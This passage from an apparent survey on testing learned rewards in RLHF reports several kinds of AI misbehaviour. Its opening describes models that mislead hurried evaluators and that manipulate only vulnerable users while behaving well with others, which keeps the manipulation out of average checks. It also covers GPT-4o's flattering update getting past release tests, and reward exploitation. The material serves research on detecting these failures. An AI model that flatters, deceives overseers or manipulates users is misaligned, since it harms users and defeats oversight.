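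The short time limits presumably made the evaluators easier to fool, and the models were weak by current standards. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, and that more effort should go into each label as the policy improves. A hundred judgements from people with an hour and the relevant sources may be more useful than several thousand made in three minutes each. Spot checks by developers are a weaker safeguard because, as Wen and colleagues point out, developers can be fooled too.

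A policy can also learn to mislead only some people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A random sample of 400 conversations would include only about eight with vulnerable users, and a developer who looked at average ratings would see a small improvement. Real users may give fewer clues about their vulnerability than simulated ones, so the 2% figure doesn't apply directly to them.

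### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An error of this kind affected ChatGPT when it was already in wide use. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

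OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's use of memory and of more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably added to the shift towards flattery. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

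Adding a reward signal can reverse a model's behaviour even when no existing label changes. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and new user ratings score it 2 points above. If user ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, the flattering answer scores 0.25 points lower overall. At 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training then pushes the policy towards flattery on every prompt where the two signals conflict in this way.

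The tests before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and measured their ratings, which version they preferred and how they used the model. The results were good, but people who reward flattery in training ratings will also reward it in tests. The automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the user results, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block future releases over such problems, even on qualitative evidence.

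OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish the weights of the signals or results from training without the user ratings, so it is unclear how much those ratings contributed. The case is still good evidence that an error shared between training and testing can get past a large company's checks, and that a few people judging by different standards can notice a problem that doesn't show up in thousands of ratings.

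### Standards that change between rounds

Annotators' standards can also drift over months of work. People get tired, learn shortcuts, pick up habits from colleagues, or get used to what the policy writes. If a third-round policy beats a second-round one by more than expected, either the policy has improved or the annotators' standards have changed.

Comparisons give some protection against changes in annotators' standards between rounds. Suppose annotators score responses out of 100 and become 10 points stricter. A policy that improved by 10 points would then get the same score as before. Annotators who compare two responses side by side apply the same strictness to both, so becoming stricter doesn't change which one they prefer. But comparisons don't help if annotators change what they look for, for example by giving more weight to detail and less to accuracy.

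Drift in annotators' preferences is most harmful when it follows the policy. Suppose annotators at first prefer answers of 200 words, and a flaw in the reward model makes each round's policy write answers 50% longer than annotators currently prefer. After reading 300-word answers, annotators find that length more normal, and their preferred length moves a quarter of the way towards it, to 225 words. The next policy writes about 340 words. After four rounds, annotators would prefer answers of 320 words, 60% longer than at the start, and each round's labels would make the change look like an improvement. These numbers are invented, and real annotators might instead grow tired of long answers.

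A developer can check for drift by setting aside a few hundred comparisons from the first round and mixing them into every later batch. The responses in these pairs never change, so a shift in the labels beyond ordinary inconsistency must come from the annotators or their instructions. If annotators chose the longer answer in 55% of 400 such pairs at first and 65% later, the rise would be clearly more than chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points. How often the new labels match the old ones is a less useful measure, because both carelessness and drift lower it.

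If the labels have shifted, the developer should next check whether the same people gave them. Staff turnover can change the average standard even when no individual has changed, so comparing only the annotators who worked in both rounds shows whether individuals changed. It also helps to show the old pairs to a few people who have never seen the policy's outputs. If these newcomers agree with the first-round labels and the regular annotators no longer do, the regulars have probably adapted to the policy. The developer can then bring in new annotators for part of each batch or review the original instructions with the regulars. If the newcomers agree with the regulars instead, it is more likely that people misunderstood the task in the first round, and the developer should replace the old labels.

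## Testing whether the learned reward is robust

Developers usually judge a learned reward by the policy they trained on it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained new policies on previously learned rewards and found that a good original policy is weak evidence of a good reward.

### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

McKinney and colleagues ran their main relearning test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a cost for large movements. In each run, a simulated annotator compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips, in 50 batches. The researchers varied how long the original policy trained between batches, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. At each setting, they learned ten rewards, froze them, and trained five new policies from scratch on each.

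More training between batches improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. McKinney and colleagues examined the clips to find out why. With 1 million steps, the comparisons covered running from poor to good. With 8 million, the policy trained for 160,000 steps between batches of 40 comparisons, and most of the clips came from a policy that already ran well. They suggest that the reward model overfitted to good running and learned too little about the range between bad and good, where every new policy has to start. They didn't test this directly, for example by adding comparisons of poor clips to the 8-million-step data and checking whether the new policies improved.

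The effect did not appear in a small grid world, where the new policies did slightly better than the originals, however long the originals had trained. A direct measure of the distance between the learned and true rewards got worse after 400,000 steps, but this didn't hurt the new policies. McKinney and colleagues think a grid is too simple for gradual damage, because the original policy either finds the best route under the learned reward, in which case a new policy finds it too, or explores too little, and the whole process fails. So the evidence that longer training damages the learned reward comes from a single robot task.

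A second grid had two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, and the true reward was for staying in the inner room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room, and a single reward model sometimes gave very high scores to places missing from the comparisons. Some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to no true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward models, each fitted to a different resample of the comparisons, every new policy did at least as well as its original. Averaging reduced the falsely high scores, probably because the five models gave them to different places. It hardly changed the original policies, so testing only those would have shown no benefit from the ensemble.

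Anyone running this test should record both the learned reward and the true quality of the new policy. If the policy earns a high learned reward but behaves badly, the learned reward is flawed. If it earns a low learned reward, training has not worked yet, and the test shows little about how a policy trained on the same reward with a better algorithm would behave.

### Relearning with language models

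Nobody seems to have repeated the HalfCheetah experiment with language models. The result might be milder, because a new policy would start from a model that already writes passable answers rather than from random movements.

The closest evidence comes from Wolf and colleagues, whose restarted policies improved on the first round even when the reward model had seen only the previous policy's outputs. This is encouraging, but the restarted policy was always the same small model, and the study included no policy trained alongside the reward for comparison.

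Moving a reward to a different model seems harder. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained one 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO against 17 reward models. The policy improved much less when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or when its comparisons used prompts from a different source. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores gave no improvement. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several starting policies against four public reward models and found that the best reward model depended on the starting policy. Neither study is a true relearning test, because none of the rewards came from an iterated loop, but both suggest that developers shouldn't assume a reward that worked for one model will work for its successor.

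### Throwing the reward away

A developer who has a good policy could keep it and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues accept this if the policy only has to work passably in the environment where it was trained, though they would then describe the method as learning a policy, not a reward. The HalfCheetah results support discarding the reward, since the settings with the worst rewards produced the best policies.

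The learned reward needs to be robust when something still depends on it. A developer who restarts the policy in each round needs a reward that can train a policy from scratch, as does one who plans to move to a larger model or a better training algorithm. Selecting the best of n responses for users also requires a reliable reward. So does further training after labelling stops, which is when Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation of the reward.

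A developer who discards the reward model should still keep the comparisons, because refitting is much cheaper than collecting labels again. The developer can add comparisons of poor responses if a new policy needs them.

### Finding where quality turns down

To test how far a policy can usefully be optimised against a learned reward, a developer can save the policy at several points in training and have people judge its outputs at each one. A plot of those judgements against KL divergence shows where quality stops rising. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the usual version of this plot, which uses a gold reward model instead of people. Human judgements are a better reference because a second reward model may give too high a score to the same outputs as the first.

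Suppose the developer saves the policy at 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 nats. It is better for judges to compare each version with the one before it than with the original model, because by the later stages the policy might beat the original 95% of the time, which leaves little room to see a change. With 400 judgements per pair, or 2,400 in all, quality has probably started to fall if the later version wins less than 45% of the time.

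Fitting a curve to the early points can't replace the later judgements. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where d is the square root of the divergence. The peak is at a divergence of about 20 nats if α/β is 2.5, and about 55 nats if it is 3. A 20% error in the ratio can therefore nearly triple the divergence predicted to be safe.

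The judges shouldn't be the people whose labels trained the reward, since they may share its mistakes. They should also have enough time and information to check the answers, because people can approve of a policy more as it gets better at misleading them. Their judgements can also be used to test the reward model's accuracy at each distance. McKinney and colleagues mention a 2022 finding by Bai and others that a reward model predicted human preferences less well for responses it scored more highly.

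An overall curve can keep rising while one kind of failure gets worse. *CriticHack* (2026) found that robots trained on a visual reward model succeeded at more tasks, but a specific failure also became more common. The reward model was accurate on average but performed poorly on the cases that training made more frequent. To detect such problems, judges can mark specific faults as well as choose a winner. With 400 responses at each point on the curve, a rise in one fault from 2% to 6% would be clearly larger than chance variation.

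### Annotators left out of training

Developers usually test a reward model on randomly chosen comparisons that were kept out of training. The same people then supply both the training and test labels, so a reward model that has learned their particular habits will do well. To find out whether the model also predicts other people's judgments, the developer has to keep all the comparisons from some annotators out of training and test on those.

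Researchers can test whether a learned reward generalizes to new annotators by dividing the annotators into five groups, training five reward models that each leave out one group, and testing each model on the group it left out. Suppose the models predict 75% of new choices by annotators in their training data, but only 68% of choices by the annotators left out. If the two sets of comparisons are equally hard, the 7-point gap comes from fitting particular people. A harder test leaves out everyone from one country or profession, which is closer to what happens when a product reaches new users.

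The developer should break down the results by group. If a reward predicts 80% of choices for nine tenths of annotators and 50% for the rest, its average accuracy is 77%, which looks fine. Low accuracy for a group could mean that the reward fits its preferences poorly or that its members label less consistently, so the developer should compare the group's accuracy with how often its members repeat their own choices.

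Small groups are hard to test in practice. At 80% accuracy, 400 independent labels give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, but labels from one person aren't independent. Ten labels from each of 40 people are much more informative about a group than 100 from each of four. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) lists nine disability groups in one of its tests, and few developers could recruit 40 annotators from each.

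Published work more often compares the average scores that reward models give. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared eight demographic groups and found significant differences in average reward for at least 23 of the 28 pairs in every reward model it tested. Some of these differences may be small, since one model with a low maximum gap between groups still had one of the strongest statistical results. A gap in average scores also doesn't show whether the reward predicts any group's choices less accurately. Testing that requires labels from members of that group.

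### Pairs that differ in one feature

When a test reveals a problem, the cause may be hard to identify because two ordinary responses differ in many ways. A paired probe changes only one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) rewrote responses this way, for example by adding jargon while keeping the length roughly the same. It then measured skew, its term for how often preference models favoured the rewritten version, and collected human judgements on 100 pairs for each feature.

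The human judgements are necessary because the right skew is not always 50%, as some questions deserve longer answers. If people prefer the version with more jargon in 40 of 100 pairs and the reward model scores it higher in 70, the reward overrates jargon. Matching totals don't guarantee agreement, since people and the reward model could each favour jargon in 50 pairs and still disagree on all 100. The paper therefore also reports miscalibration, the rate at which the model disagrees with the human majority on individual pairs.

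Some probes have an obvious right answer. To test for a preference for length, a developer can pad a response with repetition. To test for a preference for agreement, the developer can write a prompt in which the user states a false belief, then pair a response that accepts it with one that politely corrects it. A set like this would have tested for the flattery that OpenAI's release checks missed in GPT-4o. After people have judged the pairs once, the developer can rerun the set on every new reward model with almost no extra work and watch for a preference that grows from round to round.

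A probe can also change the prompt and keep the response. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical responses under prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute, and a widely used type of open reward model gave higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person. If this bonus is the same for every response to a prompt, it has no effect on training that only compares responses to the same prompt. The reward model also gave higher scores to responses tailored to the attribute in the prompt. This matters more for the policy, because training would reward it for treating users differently based on that attribute.

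### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the result

All these tests take effort, so many developers rely on a public benchmark, which measures how often a reward model gives the highest score to the best of several ready-made responses. High accuracy does not guarantee that a policy trained on the reward will behave well. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), a learned reward was 96.6% accurate on pairs such as a robot arm reaching its target and one folding up. The policy trained on this reward learned to fold the arm and spin, and the reward scored this above reaching the target.

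Benchmark scores are good predictors of how well a reward model performs in best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between the models' benchmark scores and the quality of the responses they chose was 0.87.

With PPO, the same benchmark identified poor reward models but could not rank the decent ones. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, as long as they suited the policy. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

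Razin and colleagues explain part of the difference. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice. Policy training also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write, the training signal is weak, even if the ranking is right. They showed this by shrinking the gaps in a simulated true reward without changing its ranking. The altered reward was 100% accurate, but over the same training period it improved the policy much less than ordinary reward models that ranked about 60–66% of the policy's own outputs correctly.

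Some errors in the learned reward can help policy training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that training pushes a response up in proportion to its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average is about −0.82, so the push on the mediocre response is 89 times as strong as the push on the best one. The policy settles on the mediocre response and may take a very long time to move away from it. If the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1, the policy would move directly to the best one.

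They used this to adjust the accuracy measure so that it ignores a misranking when the worse response still scores below the policy's average. In tests with 13 reward models and four small language models, the adjusted measure usually predicted policy quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Two other studies, both included in the table, found weak correlations for ordinary accuracy and much stronger ones for their own alternatives. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared a multilingual version of RewardBench with a new cultural benchmark, using 17 reward models. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out reasons before they choose, and compared the accuracy of their choices with a score that also takes the reasons into account. All rows of the table except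 the first are for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

| Study | Measure of the reward model | Correlation with policy quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malik and colleagues, best of 16 | RewardBench 2 score | 0.87 |
| Razin and colleagues | Accuracy on ready-made pairs | −0.51 |
| Razin and colleagues | Accuracy on the starting policy's outputs | −0.28 |
| Razin and colleagues | Spread of scores (variance) | 0.83 |
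| Razin and colleagues | Spread and accuracy combined | 0.94 |
| Shang and colleagues | Accuracy, ordinary or adjusted | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | Multilingual RewardBench | Weaker than 0.32 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | Its own cultural benchmark | Above 0.77 |
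| *R-Align* | Accuracy of choices, three benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| *R-Align* | Score that includes the reasons, one benchmark | 0.95 |

The negative figures come from a few rewards that included the deliberately flattened one, so they don't mean that accuracy is usually harmful. The other figures are also uncertain, because with 13 reward models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value between about −0.2 and 0.8. In *R-Align*, the reward models' accuracy on the benchmark with the 0.95 result ranged only from 73% to 76%, which makes a strong correlation hard to detect.

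Papers that introduce new benchmarks keep reporting that these predict policy performance better than old ones, which is also suspicious. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports the same for individual users' preferences, with both best-of-n and PPO. The high correlations may be real, since a test that resembles the intended use should better predict performance in that use, but other teams need to confirm them. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a review, cites a finding that a reward model's weakest results predict policy quality better than its average. This makes sense if training pushes the policy toward the reward model's weak spots.

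### What simulated annotators can establish

Most of the policy-training experiments in this section used a simulated source of truth. This let McKinney and colleagues train 50 new policies at each setting and know the true score of every one, which would be far too expensive with human judges. They could also vary the amount of training while keeping the annotators the same.

Tests with simulated labels are limited because the simulation often matches the reward model's assumptions. In one set of tests, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) generated labels from a formula for human choice and fitted the reward with the same formula. McKinney and colleagues likewise drew their labels from the Bradley-Terry formula that their reward model assumed. Tests like these can't show what happens when people get tired, share a mistake, want different things or believe a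 persuasive falsehood.

A failure with simulated annotators is therefore more informative than a success. The new HalfCheetah policies did badly even though the labels followed exactly the formula that the reward model assumed, so human error can't explain the result. Wolf and colleagues' improvement over four rounds might not hold with human annotators, whose errors could undo it. Neither kind of experiment shows how often a problem occurs in practice.

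A gold reward model can also share faults with the reward models it is used to test. If both overrate long answers, the gold score will rise as the policy pads its responses. Shang and colleagues repeated their measurements with a different gold model and with a GPT judge, and found similar trends, so a quirk of one model is less likely to explain the results. But language models may share biases that people don't have. Comparing simulated labels with human labels in every round would reveal this, as it would for any AI judge.

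### The tests in order of cost

A failed test is often a reason to run another round, since fresh labels can correct many faults. But a developer should stop when the next batch would probably reproduce the same fault in the reward model. The clearest sign of this is that well-informed judges prefer the previous round's policy while the regular annotators prefer the new one. More labels from those annotators would then make the reward worse, so the developer should change the instructions, the time allowed for each label or the annotators themselves before collecting more.

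The costs below are based on 50 cents per label, three judges for each probe, and three features with 100 pairs each. Careful judgements by experts would cost much more.

| Test | Cost | Result that should stop the next round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark accuracy | Computing only | None by itself |
| Left-out annotators | A few refits, if the developer recorded who gave each label | Accuracy for one group stays near 50%, and the next batch would come from the same pool of people |
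| Paired probes | About $450 once, then computing only | The regular annotators prefer the faulty version, such as an answer that accepts a false claim |
| Fresh judgements at six divergences | At least $1,200 per round | Well-informed judges prefer the previous policy, but the regular annotators prefer the new one |
| Relearning | Several full training runs, plus judgements | New policies earn a high learned reward but behave badly, and the next round would restart the policy on that reward |
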